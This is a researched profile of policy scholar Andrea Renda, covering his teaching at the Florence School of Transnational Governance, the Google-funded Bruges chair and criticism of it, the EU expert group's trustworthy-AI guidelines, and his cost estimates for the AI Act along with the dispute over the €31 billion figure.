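# Andrea Renda at the Florence School of Transnational Governance, and his work on European AI policy

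## What is Andrea Renda's post in Florence, and what does he teach there?

Andrea Renda is a scholar of law and economics who studies how governments should regulate, particularly in digital technology. His main job is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He also teaches part time at the Florence School of Transnational Governance (STG), part of the European University Institute (EUI). He sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020 and wrote its ethics guidelines for AI. He later worked on estimates of what the EU's AI law would cost companies. His CEPS staff biography, *Andrea Renda*, lists an economics degree from Luiss in Rome, a master's in law and economics from Hamburg and a doctorate in the same field from Rotterdam.

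European states created the EUI, a postgraduate institution, by treaty in 1972, and it admitted its first 70 researchers in 1976. It is an intergovernmental organisation separate from the EU and had 23 member states in 2025, according to the European University Institute's *Chair (or Assistant Professors) in Digital Governance and Policy Innovation* (2025), an information paper for job applicants. The EUI founded the STG in 2017 to teach "governance beyond the State", meaning policy on matters that cross borders, such as climate, migration and data. The school offers a two-year master's degree, executive courses for people already in work, and fellowships. Its yearly budget is about €20 million, according to the European University Institute's *Director of the Florence School of Transnational Governance* (2025).

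Much of Renda's work on AI concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, including social scoring and certain systems that manipulate people. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, if the provider manages risks, documents the system, maintains the quality of its data and makes human oversight possible. The provider or, in some cases, an outside body must also check that the system meets these requirements before it goes on the market, which is called a conformity assessment. Some other uses carry only transparency duties. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The rest, such as spam filters, face almost no new obligations. General-purpose AI models,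 the kind behind ChatGPT, have a separate chapter because they can do many tasks and so can't be sorted by a single use. Their developers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test for and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

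### A part-time professorship

Renda is a part-time professor in Florence. The European University Institute's page on him gives his title as "Part-time Professor", without naming a subject, while the biography further down uses "Adjunct Professor". The school seems to use the two terms interchangeably. Other organisations' biographies do name his subject. CEPS lists him as "Adjunct Professor of Digital Policy", and PubAffairs Bruxelles, which organises debates on EU affairs, lists him as "Part-Time Professor of Digital Policy".

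A chair at the STG is a full-time job on a five-year contract, which the European University Institute (EUI) can extend by three years, depending on the holder's performance and available funding. The EUI's *Chair in Digital Politics, Economy and Society* (2022), another paper for applicants, lists the holder's expected duties: teaching on a compulsory first-year course and more advanced ones, designing executive training, recruiting and supervising students, attracting funds, planning five years of research and helping to manage the school. A committee that includes outside experts interviews the candidates, and the EUI's Academic Council makes the appointment.

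The European University Institute's 2025 paper on the director's job has two sentences on part-time professors, who are scholars from other institutions and "high-level practitioners" working on the school's various themes. Their role in running the school is unclear. One of its five main governing bodies, the "Staff and Full-Time Faculty Committee", excludes them, judging by its name, but there is also a Faculty Board, whose membership the paper does not define.

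In December 2022 the school had eight full-time chairs and 22 part-time professors. In the academic year 2024–25 it had eleven full-time and 24 adjunct professors, according to *Florence School of Transnat10nal Governance*, an illustrated annual review from the European University Institute. In both years, roughly seven in ten of the school's professors had a post like Renda's.

The school has twice sought a full-time professor in his field. The 2022 search was for a chair in digital politics, economy and society, with an emphasis on data flows, cyber security, online content, platforms and competition, but not AI. The new professor would also pilot a programme bringing together all the school's digital scholars, and could start in September 2023. In May 2025 the school advertised a chair in digital governance and policy innovation, or two assistant professorships instead, with a planned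 start in January 2026. This time it included "the implementation and regulation of AI" among the areas it wanted covered.

Who got these jobs is unclear. The first search may have led to an appointment, since the number of full-time professors rose from eight to eleven. But the school was advertising a senior digital post again two years later, and the only digital chair in its 2024–25 review is a different one, on AI and democracy. The second search may have led to the appointment of Claire Boine. A list that the European University Institute updated on 19 November 2026 includes her as a full-time assistant professor, directly after Kalypso Nicolaidis, who teaches at the STG. The list does not give Boine's department, so it is a guess that she was hired through the 2025 advertisement.

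### When the post began, and whether it continues

The EUI page has no start date for the post, so it has to be inferred from Renda's biographies, several of which are out of date. The EUI's own biography, among the oldest, still lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at CEPS, although he became Director of Research on 1 November 2023, and as a member of the expert group, which finished its work in 2020. But it also lists his seat on an advisory board of the European Parliament "since October 2020". Its latest version must therefore date from between October 2020 and November 2023, probably nearer the earlier date, and he was already at the school by then.

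The fifth cohort of the master's degree arrived in September 2024. If the degree has one intake a year, the first cohort arrived in September 2020, and a second-year course like Renda's could not have run before autumn 2021. A start in about 2020 or 2021 would fit all this. He could have begun earlier if he taught only executive courses at first, since the school dates from 2017. The first biography with a firm year is *Andrea Renda*, for a 2023 event held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). By then he was "Part-Time Professor of Digital Policy".

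He probably still holds the post. The CEPS staff biography dates from about the end of 2023, since it includes the new director's title and an advisory role "for the year 2023". A later profile on the OECD's events site, also called *Andrea Renda*, is undated, but it lists positions missing from the CEPS biography, such as a seat on the board of Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. It still gives his title as "Adjunct Professor of Digital Policy", though it was not edited very carefully, since it calls Italy's communications regulator OFCOM, which is the British one. The introduction to CEPS's *Andrea Renda*, a profile its training arm had online in July 2026, uses the present tense for his teaching of digital policy at the EUI.

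In August 2026, AI World, a project website that lists Renda as principal investigator, had a page titled *Andrea Renda* under the heading "CEPS & European University Institute". The page is weaker evidence that he still held the Florence post than it seems, because the text below the heading repeats his 2023 CEPS biography. Organisations copy these biographies from one another and rarely remove old details, so a post that had ended could stay listed for years. However, none of the biographies gives an end date.

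### The Google Chair in Bruges

Renda once held a chair in digital innovation, but it was in Belgium, at the College of Europe, a postgraduate college in Bruges that prepares students for careers in and around the EU institutions. The college set up the chair with Google's money and announced Renda as its first holder in *New – Google Chair in Digital Innovation*. The plans included a course called "Policies for Digital innovation", a lecture series and an annual conference. AI was one of six listed topics, which also included online platforms and the data economy. Renda held the chair from September 2017 to August 2020, according to the PubAffairs Bruxelles biography. No one succeeded him, and a notice on the college's page for the chair says it had "ceased to exist" as of September 2020. Renda stayed on in Bruges as a visiting professor of competition policy and the digital economy.

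In April 2018 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, criticised the sponsorship in *Google Chair's Inaugural Lecture Discusses a Google Priority*. The priority was self-driving cars, which Google's parent company was developing. In his first lecture as chairholder, that January, Renda had asked who should pay when such a car hurts someone. The Project complained that Renda, "in line with Google's views", had been sceptical of strict liability, under which the developer pays for the damage whether or not it was at fault.

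The passage the Project quotes supports its complaint only in part. In it, Renda describes a debate over strict liability for developers. Some people want it, he says, while one side in every such debate, whether about medicines or nuclear energy, warns that too much of it puts firms off doing business at all. He then gives the opposing case, that victims need "a deep pocket" to compensate them. The Project calls this "quick lip service" but, to its credit, also reports that he had not reached a conclusion and meant to use the three-year post to study the question. He spent more words on the argument that suits Google, and a listener might have heard a leaning in that, but he took no side in the quoted words.

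Self-driving cars were also only one of the lecture's topics. The College of Europe's *Inaugural Lecture of the Google Chair in Digital Innovation* (2018) dates the lecture to 17 January 2018 and gives the title as "Ex machina: Ethical and policy challenges in the age of algorithms". Its summary covers ethics and policy in general and doesn't mention cars or liability.

The Project's other allegations are more serious because they do not depend on how one interprets a few sentences of a talk. It pointed out that Google was a corporate member of CEPS, and that Renda had published numerous papers and commentaries there that mirrored the company's positions on antitrust enforcement. None of the papers disclosed Google's support for CEPS. He also wrote or co-wrote at least four Google-funded academic papers, on subjects including antitrust, copyright and net neutrality. The complaint about disclosure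 would stand even if every argument in the papers were sound. It has less force against the Bruges lecture, because the sponsor's name was in the title of the post. The article includes no response from Renda, CEPS or the College, and it does not discuss Florence.

### The teaching

The CEPS biography credits Renda with two courses at the school, "Regulation of Emerging Technologies" and "AI Policy: ethics, policy and governance challenges". The European University Institute's online catalogue for the master's degree, *School of Transnational Governance*, lists the first as a second-year course with Renda as the only professor. It doesn't list the AI course under that title. It lists a second-year seminar called "AI Governance", with no professor named, and a course on "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy" taught by Daniel Innerarity, a Spanish philosopher. Renda's AI course may have been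 renamed or discontinued, or may have belonged to another programme. It is also unclear how current the catalogue is, since its footer is dated March 2022 but the page was still online in November 2025.

No syllabus for either course appears to be public, so their content has to be inferred from their titles and his other work. His listed research interests run from the evaluation of regulation and competition policy to "the ethical and policy challenges of emerging digital technologies". The subtitle of the Bruges lecture and the full name of the AI course are both close to that last phrase, and he probably brought some of the Bruges material to Florence. The Bruges chair's stated concern was that policymakers struggle to keep track of fast-changing technology, with legal rules that are often patchy. A course on regulating emerging technologies would almost certainly have to address the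 same problem.

The rest of his teaching is in executive education, where the school ran 41 training activities for 1,581 participants in 2024–25. According to his CEPS biography, Renda teaches in and coordinates several courses, on digital platforms, high-quality regulation, agile governance (roughly, rules that governments revise as the technology changes), digital identity, and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. None of the five is specifically about AI. According to the same biography, he also directs two research projects at the school, ACE BRAIN (on blockchain, regulation and innovation) and another on the future of work, and contributes research to its Global Peace Tech Hub.

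The best-documented example of his AI teaching in Florence is a three-day seminar on algorithmic bias. The European University Institute's programme, *AI & Biases* (2023), lists him for two 90-minute sessions on the morning of the last day, 18 October 2023, called "Policymaking with and for AI: Key challenges". They made up three of the seminar's roughly 22 hours. The title presumably covers both governments' use of AI and the rules they write for it. The intended audience included public managers who draft regulation and people who evaluate existing laws, work that is close to Renda's own specialism.

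Other instructors dealt with the technology and its uses. Emilia Gómez of the Commission's Joint Research Centre taught the foundations of ethical AI, and other sessions covered hiring algorithms and facial recognition. Pilar Manchón, a senior director at Google, taught the session after Renda's, on what private companies do about fairness. Innerarity coordinated the seminar with Ruth Rubio-Marin, a fellow professor at the school.

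Innerarity, not Renda, holds the school's Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Democracy, which studies how AI systems affect democratic politics. The Spanish government and the EU's NextGenerationEU recovery fund finance it. In 2024–25 the chair repeated the training on algorithmic fairness. It also organised a conference on AI governance in Santiago de Chile with the UN's economic commission for Latin America. More than 2,000 people followed the conference in person or online. The chair also published a handbook on a democratic approach to AI in Ibero-America, and in May 2025 it brought together at least 28 experts for its fourth high-level policy dialogue.

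The school does not depend on Renda for its general teaching on AI policy either. The European University Institute's *AI and Governance* describes a nine-session online course, held from 28 January to 25 February 2025, mainly for officials who make or carry out AI policy. The course covered national and international policy, the role of private companies, and the choice between binding and voluntary rules. Its director was George Papaconstantinou, a full-time professor at the school and a former Greek finance minister. The other instructors were a research fellow, a former Commission director-general, a professor from the University of East Anglia, and José Manuel Barroso, the former President of the European Commission, who, like Renda, is a part-time professor at the school.

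## What did Renda and the EU's expert group mean by trustworthy AI?

The expert group used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Renda worked with much the same ideas but wanted to sort them by legal force, so that companies could tell obligations from recommendations. The AI Act later made most of the group's requirements law, including some that Renda would have left voluntary.

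### The expert group

The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Its coordinator at the Commission, Nathalie Smuha, described the work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The 52 members came from 28 countries and included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, companies and civil society organisations. Many lists of ethical principles for AI already existed, so the group's main task was to work out what a developer should do to follow them. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people over six weeks, and met representatives of the member states in January 2019.

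Business had about half the seats in the expert group. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM and three from lobbying associations, but only four experts in ethics. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), internal documents show that the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only when a smaller union withdrew to make room for it.

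Renda was an independent member, so he had to act in the public interest and have no conflicts of interest. He held the Google-funded chair in Bruges throughout his membership. He told EUobserver that this had not interfered with his membership, that Google had no part in choosing him for the chair, and that he had contributed "very proactively" to the group. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence. He also wrote for the AI Alliance, the Commission's online discussion forum, where the Commission lists him as a member of the group. These sources don't show which passages of the guidelines he wrote. Published accounts of the drafting name several members who fought over particular passages, but he isn't among them.

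### The guidelines, and what became law

The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the three components. Lawful AI respects existing laws. Ethical AI also respects principles and values that the law may not cover. Robust AI works reliably in its technical and social setting, which matters because a system built with good intentions can still do harm. The guidelines largely assume lawfulness and deal with the other two components.

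The expert group started from four principles, drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The group derived seven requirements from these principles.

Software that ranks job applicants' CVs is a useful test of the expert group's seven requirements, because the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain the Act's main rules for such systems. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

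| Requirement in the guidelines | What it would mean for a CV-screening tool | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Recruiters can read the rejected CVs and overrule the ranking | Legal duty (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | The ranking is accurate, and applicants can't trick it with hidden keywords | Legal duty (Articles 9 and 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | The training data suit the job, and CVs stay confidential | Data quality is a legal duty (Article 10); privacy depends mainly on data protection law |
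| Transparency | The vendor explains how the tool works and what its limits are | Legal duty towards authorities and employers (Articles 11 to 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The tool doesn't mark down women or older people, and the vendor consults those it affects | Checking the data for bias is a legal duty (Article 10); consultation is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The vendor considers energy use and effects on the job market | Mostly voluntary |
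| Accountability | Auditors can examine the tool, and rejected applicants can seek redress | Risk management and records are legal duties (Articles 9, 11 and 12); redress comes from other rules |

The match is looser than it looks in the table. Article 13 requires the vendor to inform the employer, not the applicant. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the tool, and Article 86 gives them a right, in some cases, to an explanation of a decision. On fairness, Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but no article defines how equal the results for men and women must be. A vendor could check its data carefully and still sell a tool that disadvantages one group. A rejected applicant would then need to rely on discrimination law.

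Environmental and social well-being fared worst of the seven requirements. EUobserver found a footnote in which the Commission called it "too vague for a legal act". The outlet reported that the 2021 proposal left out two of the requirements, though the footnote it quotes covers only this one. The European Parliament then tried to restore it, which Öko-Institut's *The European Parliaments amendments to the AI Act* welcomed. The final Act mainly encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct on sustainability (Article 95).

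The third chapter of the guidelines lists questions that developers and users of AI can ask themselves about each requirement. The Commission began testing the list with companies and other organisations in summer 2019, and the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The Commission offers it as a PDF and a prototype web tool. A vendor of software that ranks CVs might use it to check whether recruiters can overrule the ranking in practice. Using the list is voluntary, and a bad answer has no legal consequence.

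The group's second main document, the policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019, contains 33 recommendations for the EU and its member states, on matters including skills, research, data, funding and regulation. The group wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI, and any new rules to be stricter where the risk was higher, the approach the AI Act later took. It also called for a ban on using AI to score people on a mass scale. According to Klöver and Fanta, two members with opposed interests were jointly responsible for the drafting: Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope. Pachl later told EUobserver that the part on regulation had come out "rather watered-down".

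### Renda's alternative

In February 2019, between the draft guidelines and the final version, Renda published *Artificial Intelligence*, the report of a CEPS task force he had chaired. The task force met four times in 2018. About 30 of its 39 listed members worked for companies, business associations or consultancies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM, and none worked for a consumer group or a trade union. The report presents its recommendations as the task force's, but a disclaimer states that the views are Renda's own and that members may not share them, so it seems safest to attribute the recommendations to him.

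Of the 44 recommendations, 25 concern the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). Renda's main complaint was that the draft treated all its provisions alike. It included, for example, a right to opt out of even indirect decisions by AI. He argued that, taken literally, this could require a doctor or border guard to stop using software whenever someone objected. If the EU enforced such provisions, the result would be "massive over-regulation", and if it didn't, they would be wishful thinking. He also asked whether a system whose decisions nobody could explain would be illegal or only unethical.

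He proposed three levels instead:

- **Lawful AI** follows principles that bind everyone: do no harm, protect people's integrity and privacy, respect their dignity, and protect their freedom and the democratic process.
- **Responsible AI** adds good practice, such as human involvement, monitoring and explanations.
- **Sustainable AI** also serves the EU's wider goals, such as lower carbon emissions, decent work and better education.

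The first level would be enough for most uses. The EU would require the third only in particular settings, such as software that public authorities buy, and perhaps healthcare.

Renda's scheme and the AI Act would treat the CV tool differently because they make different duties legally binding. Under Renda's scheme, a vendor who designed the tool to reject women would break the law. If the tool rejected women without the vendor intending it, selling it would not be unlawful in itself, but the vendor would be liable for the discrimination. Oversight by a recruiter would mostly count as good practice, beyond what data protection law already required. The AI Act requires that oversight, as well as documentation and checks on the data, whatever the vendor intended.

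Several changes in the final guidelines match his criticisms. The draft had a fifth principle, "do good". Renda objected that most ordinary software, including advertising software, would fail it, and the group dropped the principle. The group also reduced the ten requirements to seven, after some task force members had complained of overlaps, and made "lawful" a separate component. Inside Privacy's *EU high level working group publishes ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) described the new framework as more streamlined, with more on conflicts between requirements. But hundreds of other people had commented on the draft, so it's hard to say how much Renda influenced these changes. He didn't get the hierarchy he wanted, since the guidelines treat all seven requirements as equally important.

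His case for sustainable AI was partly about Europe's place in the world. He thought the United States and China were probably unwilling to lead on global rules for AI, and that the EU could. Because the EU could not compete with them in every area, he thought it should concentrate on sectors where it was already strong, such as manufacturing and healthcare, and become known for AI that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, climate and similar matters that 193 countries agreed in 2015. He regretted that neither the draft guidelines nor the Commission's plan for AI made this link. The weakness in his case is that his own scheme leaves sustainable AI voluntary almost everywhere, so Europe's distinctive contribution would have depended largely on what its public authorities chose to buy and fund.

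Renda was cautious about regulation. He preferred "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would publish the guidelines, watch the market, and consider stronger measures only if companies fell short. He saw too little reason for mandatory standards or public certification. He argued that early standards can lock an industry into poor technology, and that consultancies and technology firms were already producing tools for checking AI systems. The first argument is serious, but the second is less convincing because Accenture and IBM, whose tools he cited, had seats on the task force.

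Renda differed from industry on liability, though. In 2019 he recommended a form of strict liability for AI, especially for products sold to consumers, with exemptions that the Commission would have to specify. The Tech Transparency Project had accused him a year earlier of sharing Google's scepticism about strict liability.

### "Ethics washing"

The best-known attack on the guidelines came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In an op-ed published in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has extracts under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

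One of his objections to the name was that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI will just be better at behaving badly. Other ethicists have also rejected the term, as Freiman noted in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022). The guidelines can be partly defended because, as Smuha explains, their three components also apply to the people and processes behind a system. But a vendor can still go through the assessment list for its CV tool without anyone asking whether the vendor deserves trust.

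His more damaging charge concerned "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should never allow. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draft some. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides that it is AI. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove any mention of "non-negotiable" uses. He also said that industry members had threatened to leave over the word. The final version describes covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

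This account comes mainly from people who lost the argument. Pachl supports it and named Bonefeld-Dahl as a leading opponent of the term, but Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Olle Häggström also agreed with Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but the two had worked together on passages that the group rejected. Still, anyone can confirm that the words are missing from the final text.

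Academics as well as industry pressed for cuts. According to Klöver and Fanta, the expert group reduced a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. Floridi's laboratory had funding from Google and Microsoft, but many researchers without such funding also thought these scenarios unrealistic in 2019. Smuha recalls that the public comments on the draft were just as divided.

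Renda's report partly supports each side. He wanted the guidelines to include a list of prohibited uses, which is more than the group agreed to. His examples were autonomous weapons for which no human is accountable, and life-or-death decisions left entirely to software, such as who receives a kidney. He put social credit scoring under "borderline" uses, although his discussion concludes that the EU should rule it out. But Metzinger's deeper complaint, he told Times Higher Education, was that companies cultivate ethics debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. Renda's plan to try self-regulation first would have allowed such a delay, even if that was not its purpose.

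The AI Act addresses much of this. Its bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Of the four red lines, only the scoring of citizens became a near-complete ban. The Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases involving serious crimes, missing people or terrorist threats, and it classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them. For covert AI, it requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military AI. The Act also bans some things that were not on the reported list, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. On long-term risks, it goes well beyond the footnote. Its preamble mentions loss of human control among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful general-purpose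 models have to reduce.

It is harder to tell whether the guidelines delayed the law. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of regulation in November 2018 to finish them, so they delayed that discussion by at least a few months. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethicists criticised the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI for ignoring its own experts' advice. But by then the Commission's work programme already listed possible legislation for early 2021, according to Niklas and Dencik in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, and the Commission proposed the law that April, two years after the guidelines. Some companies may well have hoped that ethics would replace regulation, but the Commission used the guidelines as a starting point for the law.

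## What did his research say the AI Act would cost, and how did it want the law designed?

Renda led the study that supported the European Commission's estimates of what the AI Act would cost companies. He and his co-authors estimated that the main duties would cost about €29,000 for an average high-risk system, or 17% of its development cost. That figure excludes internal quality controls, which could cost a firm that has none far more than all the other duties together. In two 2022 papers, he and other co-authors argued that the draft law oversimplified how companies build AI and fitted badly with other EU laws. The final Act follows several of their recommendations but is stricter than they wanted on general-purpose AI models.

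### The 2021 cost study

The Commission's digital department commissioned the study for its impact assessment, the analysis of costs and benefits that accompanies a major legislative proposal. Thirteen people from CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, wrote it, and the report carries a notice that the views are theirs alone. They finished in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the law. They had no final legal text, so they estimated the cost of the five requirements in the Commission's 2020 White Paper: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

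Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, they listed the tasks a firm would have to do, such as checking data or holding meetings, and used standard tables from the German government to estimate how long each would take. They multiplied the hours by €32, an average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

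The five requirements cost €29,277 in total. Robustness and accuracy was the most expensive at €10,733, nearly half of it for security testing. Human oversight cost €7,764, most of which was a tenth of a data scientist's salary, though it was not yet known what kind of oversight the law would require. Record-keeping cost €4,390, information €3,627 and training data €2,763.

Many firms already do some of this work, so the team subtracted part of the cost to account for it. The average reduction for 2025 was 36%, which brings the cost down to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost. This discount is mostly guesswork. The team assumed that existing practice could cover at most half the cost, applied the full 50% reduction to the IT industry, and gave other industries smaller reductions based on how much data they use. That produces an average reduction of only about 9% in 2020. The rest comes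 from assuming that other industries would catch up with IT by 2025, most of them largely or completely.

Other choices probably made the estimate too low. Industry participants told the team that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling that rate would raise the total to about €40,000. The team left out legal advice, which it found cost €250 to €1,600 an hour, so twenty hours would add between €5,000 and €32,000. It also didn't estimate the cost of delays in reaching the market or of the harms the law might prevent, so the study can't show whether the law is worth its cost.

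Certification was a separate cost. Having an outside body examine one system would cost about €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already needed a similar check. Alternatively, a firm could set up a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, and have the outside body audit it. For a firm with 100 employees, setting one up and certifying a first product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. These figures came from one expert on health software, Koen Cobbaert of Philips. Six of the 11 survey respondents at the team's workshop considered them the most realistic.

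### One firm with one system

The 17% average is of little use to a firm with a single product, because quality controls cost about as much for one AI system as for several. The table applies the study's figures to two firms that choose the audited quality system, each with 100 employees and one €170,000 AI system. The second firm already has a quality system and someone to run it, and its existing practice covers half of what the five requirements demand, the most the study allows.

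| Cost | No existing controls | Most controls in place |
|---|---|---|
| Five requirements | €29,277 | €14,638 |
| Quality system and first certification (one-off) | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly audit and upkeep | €71,400 | €9,000 |
| **First year** | **€293,677–430,727** | **€141,388–198,438** |
| **Each later year, if the five requirements recur** | **€100,677** | **€23,638** |

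The first firm would pay roughly twice the system's development cost in the first year. The second would pay an amount about equal to the development cost, mainly for audits and a system to manage information security; upgrading its quality procedures would cost only about €5,400. These sums may count some paperwork twice. The study is also inconsistent about annual upkeep. Its table lists €71,400 for both kinds of firm, but according to the text, €62,400 of this is for an employee whom a firm with a quality system already has. The figures above follow the text.

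A vendor of CV-screening software would pay less than either firm in the table because, under both the Commission's proposal and the final Act, it needs a quality system but can check its own compliance. Without the outside audits and reviews, the first-year cost falls to about €217,000–317,000 for a vendor starting from nothing, and €64,000–84,000 for one with most controls in place.

### The €31 billion dispute

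In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher estimate of €31 billion over five years for the EU economy. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor described as pro-industry. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller also warned, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that the Act could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

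The CEPS researchers replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They suspected that Mueller had multiplied their 17% by a forecast of all AI investment in the EU. The arithmetic supports them. Their higher market forecast adds up to about €182 billion for 2021–25, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the gap comes from:

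| Assumptions, using the higher market forecast | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system is high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| 35% are high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €11.0 billion |
| 10% are high-risk, and firms do none of the work already | €3.1 billion |
| 10% are high-risk, and firms do some of the work already | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus an outside examination of each system | €4.4 billion |

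The cost estimate depends by far the most on the share of systems that are high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that sectors worth up to 35% of the European economy were exposed, and that regulators could extend the list later. But his 35% would give a cost of €11 billion, not €31 billion. The 35% is also too high, because the Act covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for instance, the proposal covered software that assesses students or decides who gets a place. The 10% figure was also an assumption. CEPS accepted that other researchers could challenge it, and cited a range of 5–15% from the Commission's impact assessment.

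A Commission official also argued that firms must make their products robust and accurate anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was hardly necessary. His reply isn't convincing, because a law can cost careful firms little and still be necessary for careless ones. But the careless firms would then pay close to the full 17%.

Mueller's claim about small firms was better supported. CEPS objected that he had probably reached €400,000 by adding the €330,000 set-up cost to the €71,400 yearly cost. But Renda and colleagues had added the same two costs in their study, which gives a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm of 100 people without a quality system. Mueller's mistake was to apply the top of that range to a smaller business. The study's range for a firm with 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000.

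Neither side's total seems to include quality systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said his figure took them into account, but €31 billion matches the 17% calculation without them. Commission staff said including them would be "misleading", because most companies making AI already had them. If 10,000 firms had to build them from scratch, set-up alone would cost €1.9–3.3 billion, about as much as the study's estimate for the five requirements.

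The totals also depend on whether costs recur. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but they multiply it by the number of new systems each year, so they count it only once per system. If the cost were counted every year for every system, the €3.1 billion in the table would become about €7 billion. That is an upper limit because some of the work is needed only once, but firms would have to keep paying for human oversight after the first year.

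### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Companies' accounts can't settle the dispute yet, because the EU has moved to delay the high-risk duties. Most recent figures come from industry and measure other costs. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays because of regulation. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm. Delay is a real cost that the 2021 study left out, but these losses can't be the cost of complying with high-risk duties that did not yet apply.

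TechRound also puts the cost of assessing a high-risk system at six figures, in line with the worked example above. It adds that a three-person start-up with a CV-screening tool faces the same requirements as a company of 10,000 people. That is nearly right, but the Act allows the smallest firms a simplified quality system.

The €31 billion figure has stayed in use longer than the calculation behind it justifies. It reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, who had opposed "red lines" in the expert group. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued for relieving makers of machinery and medical devices of extra rules. The headline figure may have come from Mueller or from a newer estimate.

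The 2021 study doesn't cover the cost of the rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission's proposal didn't mention such models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) tried to fill this gap during the final negotiations by comparing compliance costs with the total investment in a model.

### Who should be responsible?

A company may buy an AI system, retrain it on its own data and build it into a product, and it was unclear who would then have to prove what. This problem had already come up in the cost study, and it is the main subject of *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022). Alex Engler was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped to fund the paper.

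The draft Act assumed that one company, the "provider", develops a system and another, the "user", operates it. It placed nearly all the duties on the provider. Engler and Renda described seven common arrangements, several of which did not fit this assumption. If a bank hired a contractor to build fraud-detection software, for example, the bank would count as the provider, though it might not fully understand the system, and the contractor would have no duties. Engler and Renda warned that developers could choose to work as contractors to avoid the duties.

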